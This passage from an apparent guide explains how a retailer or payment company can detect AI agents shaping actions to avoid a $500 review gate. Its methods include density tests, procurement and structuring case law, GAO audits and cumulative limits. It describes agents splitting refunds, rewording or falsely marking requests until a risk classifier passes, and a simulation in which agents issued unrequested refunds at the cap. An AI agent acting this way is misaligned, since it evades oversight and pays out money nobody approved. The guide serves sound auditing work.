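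Cattaneo and colleagues argue that binning wastes information and can make McCrary's test much less likely to detect a real jump. In the Head Start data, his test used 24 bins on each side and theirs used hundreds of individual counties, but these numbers are not directly comparable because each bin summarises several counties. McCrary cites earlier research that found binning does little harm in practice, and his own simulations gave similar results when he halved or doubled the bin width.

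The choice of bandwidth matters more, and a contractor accused of shaping could fairly ask the retailer to explain it. McCrary prefers to choose the bandwidth by eye, with an automatic rule as a guide, and asks analysts to report how far they depart from the rule. For the House elections, he used 0.02 where the rule suggested 0.13. Cattaneo and colleagues calculate the bandwidth from the data, which makes the choice harder to dispute.

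Their software guide, *Manipulation testing based on density discontinuity* (2018), also describes a more powerful version of the test. This version assumes that the distribution has the same shape on both sides of the cutoff and differs only in height there. It may not suit a refund log in which the numbers recover gradually above $500, because the two sides then have different slopes. The software counts a value equal to the cutoff as above it, so the retailer should enter $500.01 to keep refunds of exactly $500 on the lower side.

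### Moves in both directions and repeated attempts

A density test can miss shaping if operators move readings across the threshold in both directions. McCrary gives the example of teachers who mark the exam that decides which pupils attend summer school. They fail some pupils who would benefit from it and pass an equal number who would not. The test doesn't detect this because the number of pupils on each side of the pass mark stays the same.

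A contractor might similarly lower 70 refunds to $500 and add delivery costs to 70 doubtful ones, pushing them over the threshold so that the retailer's staff take responsibility for them. The two bins would still contain 120 and 110 refunds, but comparing the original orders could reveal the exchange, because the contractor would have changed which refunds are in each bin.

Ishihara and Sawada refine the condition under which a density test works. The test still works when an operator moves readings in both directions, as long as the operator cannot place them precisely and does not choose which ones to move based on which side of the threshold they fall. Only precise moves must all go in the same direction. They also show that an operator can create a gap in the density at the threshold without controlling the final reading. In their example, only students who fail an exam may retake it.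 No student can guarantee a pass, but retakes move some students from failing to passing and none from passing to failing.

An agent that resubmits only refused requests has the same effect on a risk score. Suppose 100 requests score just below the line and 100 just above. The contractor rewords and resubmits each held request once, and the new scores scatter widely, with perhaps five landing just below the line and five just above. A log of only the latest attempts then shows 105 just below and 5 just above, which is a large gap above the line with almost no excess below it. A log of the first attempts still shows 100 and 100. Comparing the two logs reveals the retries, even though the contractor cannot predict any single score.

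### Coarse readings

The tests by McCrary and by Cattaneo and colleagues treat readings as continuous, but many agent readings come in steps. If a contractor's agent issues refunds only in steps of $50, the bin that ends at the $500 threshold contains refunds and the next bin is empty. The test finds a jump there, but it would find the same jump at $450 and $550, so the retailer has to separate the effect of round numbers from that of the threshold.

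A risk score in whole points presents the same difficulty, because no readings between 9 and 10 show how the distribution behaves near the threshold. *Testing for Manipulation in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (2016), a conference paper, warns that conventional tests can perform poorly with such data and proposes one designed for them. The proposed test relies on the limit that counts at neighbouring values place on how many readings should fall at the threshold if counts change smoothly.

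For example, suppose the gate holds refunds that score 10 or more, and the log has 100 refunds at 8 points, 190 at 9 and 40 at 10. If the counts followed a straight line, a third of the 330 refunds, or 110, would score 9. Chance would typically move that count by about nine, so an excess of 80 is hard to explain by chance. The method works only if neighbouring scores would have similar counts without shaping. If most factors in the score add four points, some totals will be common and others rare even without shaping.

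### Small logs

With few records, a real cluster may not be distinguishable from chance. If the retailer had 1,000 refunds instead of 10,000, in the same proportions, the two bins would contain 21 and 4. The estimated jump would still be −1.66, but the standard error would rise from 0.38 to 1.2, so the result would no longer be significant even though the contractor would be shaping the same share of refunds.

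In McCrary's simulations with 1,000 records, his test wrongly reported a jump about 4 to 7 per cent of the time, close to the intended 5 per cent. A small log therefore does not make false alarms much more common, but it makes a negative result less informative, so a retailer should not treat a negative result as proof of honesty.

The curve method can do better here if its curve is accurate, because it uses refunds far from the line to predict those near it. When the curve predicts 12 and 11 refunds, a split as uneven as 21 and 4 in the contractor's favour would happen by chance about once in a thousand times.

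A payment company with many small operators could combine information across them. Kubota and Sugasawa treat the readings near a threshold as coming from a mixture of people who responded to it and people who did not, and use information from other groups to improve the estimate for each small group. In one simulation with 100 groups of 50 to 300 people, sharing information across groups reduced the average error in the estimated effect on spending from 0.78 to 0.33. However, the method pulls each small group's estimate towards the average, so a single dishonest contractor among 99 honest ones could look more honest than it is.

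### Curves that can bend too much

The curve method assumes that refunds would have followed a smooth curve without the threshold, which no log can fully confirm. If the retailer includes the bins at the threshold in the fit and uses a flexible enough curve, the curve will follow both the spike and the gap, and no excess will remain. Leaving those bins out prevents this, but a very flexible curve can still give poor estimates in the range left out. Jensen and colleagues set the degree of their polynomial at half the number of bins. With 18 bins, for example, the curve would have ten coefficients and, with three bins left out, only 15 points to fit.

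*Impossible Inference in Econometrics* (Bertanha and Moreira, 2016) shows that the problem is not limited to any one curve. If the natural distribution of refunds can be arbitrarily steep, as long as it has no break, it could rise to a sharp peak within a cent of $500, and no amount of data would reliably distinguish that peak from bunching. A test of the usual kind that raises a false alarm at most 5 per cent of the time will then also detect real bunching at most 5 per cent of the time.

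The result does not apply to every test. A retailer could count refunds for exactly $500.00, since a continuous distribution would almost never produce the same amount twice. But people and agents often choose round amounts, so this count is weak evidence by itself. The more practical remedy is to assume a limit on how sharply the curve bends and justify it with what the retailer knows about its business. If its products sell at many different prices, it has no reason to expect five times as many refunds between $475 and $500 as between $500 and $525, unless its best-selling machine costs $490.

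The retailer should choose the bin width, the range to set aside and the degree of the curve before looking at the contractor's refunds, then report how the result changes under other reasonable choices. Chetty and colleagues found that their conclusions held when they varied the degree and the range. If the evidence of clustering holds with a ninth-degree curve but not a seventh-degree one, the retailer needs other evidence before confronting the contractor.

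## Telling shaping from round numbers and honest caution

A cluster of refunds just below $500 can form without any shaping. Shops price goods at $499, so a full refund for one item falls a dollar under the review threshold. People also favour round numbers when they negotiate. An employee settling a dispute over a scratched table is more likely to offer $500 than $487, whether or not there is a review threshold.

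The retailer can remove the effect of prices by matching refunds to orders. If a refund equals the price the customer paid, the contractor did not choose the amount. If 35 of the 90 surplus refunds in the earlier example are full refunds for a $499 tablet, 55 are still unexplained.

The effect of rounding is harder to remove, but the retailer can compare $500 with other round amounts. If the log has 36 refunds of exactly $400, 95 of exactly $500 and 30 of exactly $600, rounding alone would explain about 33 of the refunds at $500, the average of the other two counts. The remaining 62 are only weak evidence of shaping, because people may prefer $500 to $400 or $600 when they round.

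An operator may also choose smaller actions for a good reason. A contractor might have an agent buy advertising in $450 batches and check the results before buying more. In the log, this looks like splitting a $900 purchase to avoid review. But a cautious agent sometimes stops after the first batch. If it always buys the second, even after poor results, the batches are probably small only to stay below the review threshold.

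### Agents that settle at the cap

An agent can also produce the cluster through its own habits. In 60 simulated runs with a $1,200 refund request and a $500 limit, Stettler and colleagues recorded nine unrequested $500 refunds. In 48 runs the agent correctly paid nothing and escalated the request, and in three it paid nothing but did not complete the escalation. The software blocked only one attempt to exceed the limit. When the refund tool had no limit, agents issued a refund in 54 of 60 runs.

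The habit varied by model. Qwen 3.5 issued seven of the nine refunds, and four of the six models issued none. Ten runs per model are too few to estimate a rate precisely. Seven refunds in ten runs is compatible with a true rate of about 35 to 93 per cent, and none in ten with a rate as high as 31 per cent.

If an honest contractor's model settled 70 of every 100 claims above the limit at exactly $500 and escalated the other 30, the log would have the same spike and gap as one produced by deliberate lowering. The retailer can check whether the contractor's instructions are the cause by running the model on old claims in a test environment, once with those instructions and once with plain ones. If the model settles at $500 both times, the instructions are probably not the cause.

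Stettler and colleagues note that blocking such refunds would take another rule, such as requiring the customer's recorded acceptance or a manager's authorisation. That record would also help an auditor distinguish a $500 settlement the customer accepted for a disputed claim from a $500 payment that nobody agreed to, which would need an explanation.

### A threshold that moves while round numbers stay put

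Colombian procurement is unusually good for separating these causes because its thresholds differ between buyers and change every year. The law sorts public buyers into five bands by budget. Buyers in the lowest band must hold an open tender for contracts worth more than 280 times the monthly minimum wage, and those in the highest band for contracts worth more than 1,000 times. The limit for small purchases, the simplest procedure, is a tenth of the buyer's open-tender threshold. The minimum wage changes each January, which has moved the thresholds by between 3.5 and 23 per cent a year. For the lowest band, the small-purchase limit rose from 36.4 million pesos in 2024 to 39.9 million in 2025, while multiples of a million pesos, which make up 28 per cent of the sample, stayed the same.

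Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño fitted a smooth curve to each side of the thresholds, much as in the basic method for testing a log. They found 49,631 surplus purchases below the small-purchase limit and 3,157 below the tender threshold. Those 3,157 were 63 per cent of all purchases recorded within five per cent below the tender threshold.

The surplus at the small-purchase limit includes 12,561 purchases with an estimated value exactly equal to the limit. The law allows purchases at the limit, just as the retailer's rule allows a refund of exactly $500. The surplus is still 37,070 without these purchases.

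The table shows how the surplus changed under several checks. It gives the surplus as a multiple of the number of purchases expected in a band whose width is one per cent of the threshold. The main estimates are 30.8 for small purchases and 8.4 for tenders.

| Check | Small purchases | Tenders | Equivalent for an agent log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use last year's threshold | −1.3 | −0.6 | Test $500 after the line has moved to $700 |
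| Use other bands' thresholds | −0.9 | −0.4 | Test one retailer's refunds at another retailer's line |
| Drop exact millions of pesos | 31.6 | 7.7 | Drop refunds in multiples of $50 |
| Use purchases with no value limit | 0.4 to 0.8 | −0.3 to 1.2 | Test actions that the gate never reviews |

The cluster did not shrink when the researchers dropped the exact millions, as it would have if round numbers had caused it. Dropping round amounts works less well for the retailer, because its threshold is a round number and the check would also discard every refund shaped to exactly $500.

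Consulting contracts cluster only at the threshold that affects them. They show a surplus of 2,377 at the small-purchase limit, below which they qualify for the simple procedure, but no surplus at the tender threshold, which makes no difference to them.

Some of the other comparisons found small surpluses where the threshold did not apply, mostly at its exact value. Officials seem to use the legal limit as a convenient budget figure even when it does not bind them. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño estimate that this habit accounts for at most about a tenth of the main result. A retailer could see something similar if its staff began to treat $500 as the normal size of a generous refund.

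### Using other operators as the comparison

A fitted curve is only a guess about what would have happened without the threshold. The Colombian budget bands allow a comparison with real purchases instead. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño compared buyers in the two lowest bands with buyers in higher bands who entered values in the same peso range in the same year. The higher-band buyers face the same prices and like the same round numbers, but their thresholds are at least 1.89 times as high. The researchers rescaled this comparison group to allow for differences in what larger and smaller bodies buy.

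This gave a surplus of 41,165 small purchases, compared with 34,223 from the curve for the same two bands. For tenders, the figures were 2,569 and 2,093. The estimates differ by about a fifth, but both methods show a surplus.

Buyers with lower thresholds would make a poor comparison, because the gap above their own threshold could overlap with the range under study. Similarly, a payment company judging agents' refunds near a $500 threshold could compare them with refunds from merchants that sell similar goods and have a $1,000 threshold, but not with refunds from merchants that have a $400 threshold.

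Chile sets its procurement thresholds in tax units, and a 2024 reform abolished the one at 2,000 units. Clustering there had been weak before the reform, but at the earlier rate the surplus in 2025 and 2026 would have been over 200. The estimated surplus was −49, with a standard error of 31. The drop is too large to attribute to chance, though other parts of the reform may have contributed.

For 93 per cent of the Colombian sample, the researchers used the threshold each buyer declared in its annual plan, after checking it against the legal bands. Where they could work out the threshold from budget data alone, the surplus was still clear but smaller, at 19.0 on the table's scale for small purchases. The retailer does not have to rely on the contractor's account if its own software records the threshold in force. The study is a preprint, and Espinal Maya is a partner in firms that sell services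 to Colombian public bodies.

These checks can show that the threshold causes a cluster, but not why operators respond to it. If the retailer raised its review threshold from $500 to $700, the cluster would move with it whether a contractor was splitting refunds, a contractor was honestly sending larger claims to review, or an agent was settling at the cap.

### What happened to the bunched contracts

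To distinguish these cases, an auditor has to look at what happened after each action passed. The difficulty is that the bin below the line mixes surplus actions with ordinary ones. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño separate them on average, using a method that subtracts the ordinary cases. If the bin holds N actions where the curve predicts E, the average outcome of the surplus is

(Nȳ − Eŷ) / (N − E),

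where ȳ is the average outcome in the bin and ŷ is the average expected for ordinary actions of that size.

The earlier refund log had 210 refunds just below $500, 90 more than the 120 the curve predicted. Suppose that 57 of the 210 customers later received a second payment for the same order, and that this happens with 10 per cent of ordinary refunds. The 120 ordinary refunds would then account for 12 of the second payments, and the 90 surplus refunds for the other 45. Half of the surplus refunds would therefore have a second payment, five times the ordinary rate, though the retailer would not know which 90 refunds were surplus.

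The Colombian contracts bunched below the tender threshold attracted about half as many bidders as those just above it (3.52 against 6.97). But they attracted only 0.20 fewer than ordinary contracts of the same value, which is well within the margin of error. The weaker competition therefore seems to come from the simpler procedure available to every contract below the threshold. A buyer who moved a contract below the threshold still exposed the public to that weaker competition.

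For small purchases, by contrast, the number of bidders hardly changed, but 28.7 per cent of bunched purchases went to a supplier that had won at least three of the buyer's contracts in the previous two years. The share was 19.3 per cent just above the limit and 22.2 per cent among ordinary purchases of the same value. The retailer could similarly check whether surplus refunds keep going to the same customers or cards.

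The bunched tender contracts started within five per cent of the threshold, so even a small increase would take them over it, and 46.2 per cent ended above it. It is fairer to compare how many contracts grew. About 48.9 per cent of the bunched contracts grew by more than one per cent after the award, compared with 44.1 per cent of contracts just above the threshold, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap between the bunched contracts and ordinary contracts of the same value was 9.8 percentage points, about three times its standard error. Later growth is therefore evidence of understating, but weaker evidence than the 46.2 per cent suggests.

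The gap above the threshold also suggests where the surplus below it came from. Purchases missing from the range up to 1.5 times the threshold account for 80 per cent of the surplus for tenders, but only 31 per cent for small purchases. Most of the surplus in small purchases therefore did not come from buyers trimming slightly larger ones.

Splitting could explain the rest, but the researchers found little sign of it. They checked whether the same buyer made another purchase in the same product family within 45 days. This was no more likely for bunched purchases than for others. Bunched purchases were slightly more likely to be matched by another from the same supplier, by 0.6 percentage points on a base of 2 per cent. This search would miss a purchase split across product families, but a retailer can search by order number instead.

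The other possibility is that buyers brought in purchases they would once have made another way, such as by contracting directly with a supplier. A similar change could mislead the retailer. If the contractor used to settle claims with store credit and now pays refunds of up to $500, refunds below that limit increase but the number above it doesn't fall. The log would look as if the contractor had split large refunds, although more of its payments would now go through the gate.

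### Timing around an election ban

Colombia also bans public bodies from contracting directly with a supplier in the four months before a presidential election. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño compared four election years with ten other years. Direct contracting fell by 95 per cent during the ban, which mostly shows that public bodies obeyed it. In the two weeks before the ban, direct contracting was 209 per cent above its usual level.

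With only four election years, the usual margins of error are unreliable, so the researchers calculated the effect for all 1,001 ways of picking four years from the 14. The real election years gave the most extreme rise and the most extreme fall. The increase over the full eight weeks before the ban was only 29 per cent, which other combinations of years often matched, so the rush came at the very end.

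Small purchases, which the ban allows, rose by 18 per cent while it was in force. Health and defence bodies, which are exempt, reduced direct contracting by only 20 per cent, a change that could be due to chance.

A retailer could run the same comparison when it closes a route, for example by suspending store credit for December. It would look for a rush in late November, growth in refunds below $500 during the suspension, and no change among exempt contractors. A rush before the deadline is lawful if the payments were due anyway. It would be more concerning if the contractor had issued credit before customers asked for it.

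### Which operators account for the jump

Once a log of many operators shows a jump at the review threshold, a payment company will want to know who is responsible. Testing one group at a time can mislead, because groups differ in more than one way. In Colombia, local governments run by elected officials had a surplus of 37.3 on the table's scale for small purchases, compared with 22.3 for national agencies. But local governments are mostly in the lowest budget band, where all buyers bunch more. Reweighting the national agencies to match local governments on budget, year and type of purchase raised their figure to 28.2, so those differences accounted for about two-fifths of the gap.

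Density discontinuity regression makes this kind of adjustment for several characteristics at once. Tokdar, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Density Discontinuity Regression*, model the logarithm of the ratio between the densities on the two sides of a threshold. For refunds, the equation would be

ln(g₋ / g₊) = α₀ + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …,

where g₋ and g₊ are again the refunds per dollar on either side of the line, each x is a characteristic of the operator, and each α is the effect of that characteristic with the others held constant. If the right-hand side is negative, the model sets the jump to zero, on the assumption that operators have a reason to move in only one direction.

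Suppose that large contractors shape more, which adds 0.5 to the logarithm, and that regular audits subtract 0.5. If the company audits 80 per cent of large contractors and 20 per cent of small ones, audits lower the average logarithm by 0.4 for large contractors and 0.1 for small ones. A simple comparison by size would then find a difference of 0.2 instead of 0.5, because the audits offset most of the effect of size.

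Tokdar and colleagues found this problem in 19,741 shareholder votes on proposals from the managers of US companies. Managers want their proposals to pass, and results just above 50 per cent were about 2.4 times as common as results just below. In three groups of companies split by size, the ratios were 2.28, 4.45 and 1.57, with no clear pattern. Larger companies also have more financial analysts watching them, and the regression separates the two effects. A one-standard-deviation increase in analyst coverage reduced the ratio by about 40 per cent, while the same increase in company size raised it by about 25 per cent.

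The method also estimates the shape of the distribution near the threshold. A simpler regression that uses only whether each result is above or below the threshold treats a steep slope as a jump. In the voting data, the simpler regression gave a logarithm of 1.66, roughly twice the 0.85 from a standard density test. A similar problem would arise with a contractor that sells mostly $400 goods, because its refunds naturally become rarer between $475 and $525.

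The findings depend on how much data the model uses on each side of the 50 per cent line. Tokdar and colleagues tried four widths and chose the one that best predicted the vote results nearest the line. The effect of company size was statistically significant only at that width, and it changed sign when they used all the votes. The effect of analyst coverage held at every width.

The method also needs large logs. In simulations where the model had the correct functional form, its confidence interval gave the correct sign for a modest effect in 55 of 100 samples of 5,000 records, and in 99 of 100 samples of 20,000. Even then, the regression only shows which characteristics are associated with a larger jump, so it cannot establish that a particular large, unaudited contractor shaped anything.

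### False alarms among honest operators

A payment company that tests 200 honest operators at the 5 per cent significance level should expect ten false alarms, and the chance of none is about 1 in 28,000. If it repeats the test every month, it should expect 120 false alarms a year.

Suppose another ten operators do shape their refunds and the test catches eight of them. The company then has a list of 18 operators, ten of whom are innocent. Anyone who assumed that everyone on the list was guilty would be wrong about most of them, even though the test works as designed.

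The company can use a stricter standard, flagging an operator only if chance would produce its result at most about once in 4,000 tests. This would almost eliminate false alarms, but it would catch only about two of the ten shapers. A better approach is to retest the 18 operators on the first list using new data from the following quarter. The company should then expect to flag six or seven of the shapers and, on average, 0.5 honest operators.

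The second test removes only the false alarms that arise by chance. An honest contractor that sells a $499 tablet will fail both tests, because it is still selling the tablet during the second. The company therefore has to remove price effects before it tests anyone.

False alarms can also occur together. In the Colombian study, allowing for causes shared by all buyers in the same band and year made the standard errors about five times as large, although both surpluses remained clear. Operators that use the same AI model share its tendencies. If an update makes the model more likely to settle at the cap, dozens of honest operators could develop clusters there in the same week. The company should examine the update before accusing any of them.

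### When staying below a threshold is a crime

US law shows the risk of treating a pattern as proof. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court had to decide what a person must know to be guilty of structuring cash transactions to keep banks from reporting them.

Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in Reno, Nevada, and returned a week later with $100,000 in cash. A casino official told him that the casino had to report cash transactions above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check without a report. The casino lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to nearby banks. After learning that banks also had to report these transactions, he bought cashier's checks, each for less than $10,000 and from a different bank.

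Ratzlaf admitted that he had meant to avoid the reports, but the Court overturned his conviction. The statute punished only those who broke it "willfully", and the jury was not required to decide whether he knew that structuring was illegal. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that the vote was 5–4 and that ten of the 11 appeals courts to consider the question had sided with the government.

The Court gave several examples of people who might stay below a threshold without hiding a crime. A shop owner might deposit $9,500 twice a week to reduce the risk of a tax audit, and someone else might fear that a bank's report would attract burglars. A careful person could also lawfully avoid an 1862 two-cent duty on checks of $20 or more by writing two checks for $10.

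Congress responded by removing the wilfulness requirement from the structuring offence. Prosecutors must now prove that the person structured the transactions, knew that banks had to report cash above $10,000, and intended to evade the report. They don't have to prove that the person knew structuring was illegal or that the money came from crime. The shop owner in the Court's example could therefore be guilty today.

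*Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), examined how the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), had used this law to seize money. Between fiscal years 2012 and 2015, IRS investigators used civil forfeiture, which does not require a conviction, to seize assets worth $130.6 million in 649 structuring investigations.

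Of the investigations TIGTA sampled, 83 per cent involved money from a legal source and no tax violation, according to ABA Banking Journal (2017). Another 7.5 per cent involved legal money and a tax violation, and 9.4 per cent involved illegal activity or illegal money. TIGTA put the amount forfeited in 231 legal-source cases at $17.1 million.

Investigators justified seizures mainly by the pattern of deposits and usually interviewed the owners only after the seizure. In 54 investigations the owners gave a realistic explanation or defence, and in 43 of these TIGTA found no evidence that investigators had considered it.

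The 83 per cent is not the share of people wrongly accused of structuring. Many may have avoided the reports on purpose, which is an offence whatever the source of the money. The IRS made this point in its reply, quoted in Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*. But Congress created the reports to help find crimes such as money laundering, and in most of the sampled cases the pattern did not lead investigators to one.

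In October 2014 the IRS announced that it would stop seizing legally earned money for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances. Investigations with civil seizures fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 the following year, though they had already been declining.

### Evidence to gather before a sanction

A retailer can withhold its contractor's fees or end the contract. The three elements of the US offence are a useful guide to what it should establish before doing either. A cluster in the log is a reason to investigate, but isn't enough to justify either penalty.

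To show that the contractor shaped its refunds, the retailer needs to examine individual cases. It should take a sample of refunds just below $500 and use its own order and payment records to compare each original claim with everything the customer later received for that order. If a $900 claim led to two $450 refunds, the contractor split the refund. If it led to only one, the customer may have received a fair settlement or been underpaid, but the total paid without review stayed below $500.

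If the contract states the limit and how it applies to several payments on one order, it can show that the contractor knew about the limit. If the contract doesn't explain how the limit applies, the contractor may honestly have believed that each refund counted separately.

To judge intent, the retailer can read the agent's written instructions. "Offer up to $500 on doubtful claims and escalate the rest" describes caution, while "keep each payment under $500 and send the balance separately" describes splitting. The retailer should check who wrote the instruction and when, and whether the cluster began then. If it finds no such instruction, the test with old claims can show whether the model produces the pattern by itself.

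The retailer should then ask the contractor to explain the evidence and check the answer before withholding any money. The explanation may be a $499 product, a recall or an instruction from the retailer's sales team, all of which the retailer can verify in its own records.

If the model turns out to be the cause, the fair response is to have the contractor correct the configuration. The retailer should give the contractor the test results in writing and set a date for the change, so that the contractor can't claim ignorance if the agent is still settling at $500 after that date.

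## Adding up split and repeated actions

If a customer is owed $800 and the contractor's agent pays it as two $400 refunds, both payments are well below the $500 review threshold, so a test for clustering just below $500 won't detect the split.

The same is true on a larger scale. Suppose the contractor divides 90 refunds of $600 to $900 into three uneven payments each, and the 270 payments spread over the range from $100 to $400, adding 22 or 23 to each $25 bin. If a bin in that range normally holds 300 refunds, its count typically varies by about 17 by chance. Each bin between $600 and $900 loses seven or eight refunds, which is also ordinary variation if it normally holds 60. Because the retailer would fit its curve to all these bins, the curve would bend towards the altered counts and hide part of the change.

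To find the split, the retailer has to join the payments back together and compare their total with the line.

### Linking and summing

The method has four steps:

1. Choose a linking key, which is the detail that actions must share to count as related. It can be the operator, the recipient, the order or the task.
2. Choose a time window, such as 24 hours.
3. For each action, add its reading to the readings of earlier actions that share the key and fall within the window.
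4. Flag the set if the total is above the line but no single member is.

If xⱼ is the reading of action j, tⱼ its time, W the length of the window and T the line, the total for action i is

Sᵢ = Σ xⱼ, over all j with the same key and tᵢ − W < tⱼ ≤ tᵢ.

The retailer flags the set if Sᵢ > T and every xⱼ in it is at most T. For example, its log for one day might contain these refunds:

| Time | Order | Card ending | Refund |
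|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | A | 1140 | $400 |
| 10:05 | A | 1140 | $400 |
| 14:10 | B | 7725 | $300 |
| 16:40 | C | 7725 | $250 |

When the retailer adds up refunds by order number, the two refunds on order A total $800, so it flags them. Its staff can then look up the claim and see that the customer made a single request for $800.

When the retailer uses the card as the key, it also flags the other two refunds, which total $550. But order B was a lamp that arrived broken, and order C was a coat in the wrong size. The customer would have received both refunds even if there had been no threshold, so this is a false match.

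Grouping refunds by order number avoids that mistake, but it misses a split in which the contractor books the second payment against another of the customer's orders. The retailer can use both keys with different windows, such as several months for the order number and one day for the card. Suppose a log of 10,000 refunds contains 200 pairs of unrelated refunds that went to the same card within 30 days, and 50 of those pairs total more than $500. A 30-day window for the card would flag all 50 innocent pairs. If the gaps between the refunds are evenly spread, a one-day window would flag about two.

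A task number would be a better key than either, because it groups everything the agent did in response to one instruction. But the operator's software usually assigns it, and a contractor could start a new task for each payment. The retailer, by contrast, issues the order numbers itself.

### Repeated attempts after a refusal

Linking requests also works when the contractor repeats a request instead of splitting it. The retailer matches each refused request with later ones for the same order and checks what changed. Other actions might be matched by file or account instead, and the search should cover every tool the agent can use.

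| What changed | What to check | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A lower amount | Everything paid on the order afterwards | Less risk, unless more payments follow |
| A new photograph | Whether it shows the goods from this order | Less risk, if the photograph is genuine |
| A "trusted" mark on the customer | Who added the mark, and when | No change in the refund itself |
| A different reason | The courier's and the retailer's records | New wording, unless the records support it |

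A count of attempts is weak evidence by itself because some systems instruct agents to try again. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, tells a blocked agent to look for a safer approach. The retailer needs to know whether the agent found a safer approach.

The retailer can test whether the contractor's entries lowered the score by scoring both attempts again with facts from its own records in place of those entries. In the earlier scoring example, a $450 refund scored 11 and the gate held anything that scored ten or more. If the second attempt includes a genuine photograph, which removes four points, it scores seven both at the gate and in the retailer's test. If the contractor has instead marked the customer as trusted, the second attempt scores seven at the gate but still scores 11 using the retailer's own claim history, so the four-point difference came from the contractor's entry.

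A classifier that reads text may return different results for the same request, so the retailer can run each wording 20 times with the facts unchanged. If the first wording passes four times and the second passes 16 times, the new wording made the difference. If both pass about ten times, the second attempt probably succeeded by luck, and the retailer should limit how often the agent can retry.

Lower amounts need the most care, because an agent can respond to a refusal by splitting the payment. Suppose staff refuse a $900 refund, and over the next week the agent makes three $300 payments on the same order. Each request is smaller than the refused one, so it looks less risky. The retailer should add up all payments made on the order after a refusal, for at least the life of the order, and compare the total with the refused amount.

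### Searching purchase-card records

Auditors have used linking for decades on the cards that US federal employees use for small purchases. Below a "micropurchase" threshold, a cardholder can buy without seeking competing bids. The Congressional Research Service's *Misuse of Government Purchase Cards* gives the threshold as $2,500 at first, $3,000 from 2006 and $10,000 from 2017. Federal purchasing rules forbid splitting a purchase to stay below the threshold.

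The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, used dates and vendors to look for split purchases at the Navy. Its *Navy Purchase Card Controls* describes same-day purchases from the same vendor that appeared to get around the limits. In a wider Navy audit in 2002, GAO found a cardholder who bought about $17,000 of combat boots in eight transactions in one day, and another who spent more than $30,000 at an electronics store in 14 transactions in one day. Both sets average about $2,100 per transaction, so if the payments were roughly equal, a search limited to payments within $100 below the threshold would have missed them all.

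GAO called these potential splits because matching records cannot show why a cardholder paid several times. A later GAO audit, *Government Purchase Cards* (2017), checked micropurchases from fiscal year 2014 for actual splits. Auditors requested the paperwork for a random sample of 300 of the more than 17 million purchases, with 100 each from the Department of Defense, the Department of Veterans Affairs and all other agencies, and found one split. They also searched the data for suspicious patterns and examined seven potential splits, but confirmed none.

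Two of the seven were payments to the same merchant on the same day for maintenance of military housing. The documents showed that the work was on different housing units, so the payments were for separate jobs.

These results do not show that splitting was negligible. Seven cases are too few to estimate how often a match is wrong, and GAO did not choose them at random. Finding one split in a simple random sample of 300 would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.8 per cent, or roughly 300,000 of the 17 million purchases. A random sample of single purchases is also a poor way to look for splits, because each part of a split looks ordinary on its own.

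Broader searches produce far more matches. FEDweek, a news service for federal employees, reported that auditors at the Department of Veterans Affairs found some 226,000 potential splits worth more than $560 million by matching the date, merchant, card number and amount. If the 226,000 are single payments, the average was about $2,500, a quarter of the $10,000 threshold. Matching on the amount finds two refunds of $400 but misses a pair of $450 and $350. It can also flag honest purchases of identical items.

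An older audit at the same department confirmed a larger share of split purchases, 37 of the 130 sampled (28 per cent), according to FEDweek. The auditors projected only about 100 unauthorised or improper purchases among 5,100, so the sample probably concentrated on suspicious cases. One cardholder bought 16 hospital bed cables for about $2,900, then bought 16 more at the same price from the same vendor 22 minutes later. Another split an order for three copier rentals into three transactions within four minutes.

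Sometimes the purchase itself is enough to show that a payment was split. GAO's *Governmentwide Purchase Cards* (2008) describes an Agriculture Department cardholder who paid for one Toyota Land Cruiser with three checks because its price exceeded the limit for a single check.

Detection did not always lead to a penalty. In the 2002 Navy audit, coordinators told GAO that only one of the cardholders in its report had had a card taken away and that none had been disciplined. According to GAO, the Federal Aviation Administration went further after an audit of its own cards, suspending cardholders and approving officials when its reviewers found split or other improper purchases.

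The linking method applies to agents better than the numbers do. A bank's card data identify the seller but often give little detail about the goods, so auditors had to ask for receipts. In 2017 GAO estimated that 22 per cent of transactions had incomplete documentation. The retailer already has the order behind each refund, so it can rule out many false matches in seconds if its software stores the original claim as well as the payment.

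### Adding up a day's cash

US law requires banks to add up split cash transactions. Under *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. The rule covers all of a bank's domestic branches, so deposits made at different branches count toward the same total. Cash paid in and cash paid out are counted separately, so a $6,000 deposit and a $6,000 withdrawal do not trigger a report.

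Banks total deposits by person rather than by account. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) gives the example of someone who deposits $5,000 in a personal account and, later that day, $6,000 in an employer's account. A bank that knows the same person made both deposits must report the $11,000 total.

Companies are harder to link. FinCEN tells banks to presume that separately incorporated businesses are independent, even if they have the same owner, which means their deposits should not be added together. A bank can set the presumption aside on evidence such as shared staff and premises, or one company repeatedly paying another's expenses. If it finds that two companies are not independent, it must add a $6,000 deposit by one to a $5,000 deposit by the other on the same day.

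Another reporting rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), groups cash instalments by transaction, much as the retailer groups refunds by order number.

The bank's duty depends on what it knows. A retailer that copied this condition would give its staff a reason not to look for connections, so its software should calculate the total whether or not anyone suspects one.

### Cumulative limits

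The retailer can also calculate the total before it pays. A cumulative limit applies the threshold to the sum of related actions over a period. If A is the amount already paid on an order, x the new request and L the limit, the gate lets the request through only if

A + x ≤ L.

With a $500 limit on total refunds per order, the first $400 refund passes. The second would bring the total to $800, so the gate holds it, and staff can review the whole claim before the other half is paid. Splitting cost the contractor's agent only 5 cents per extra payment, but it no longer avoids review.

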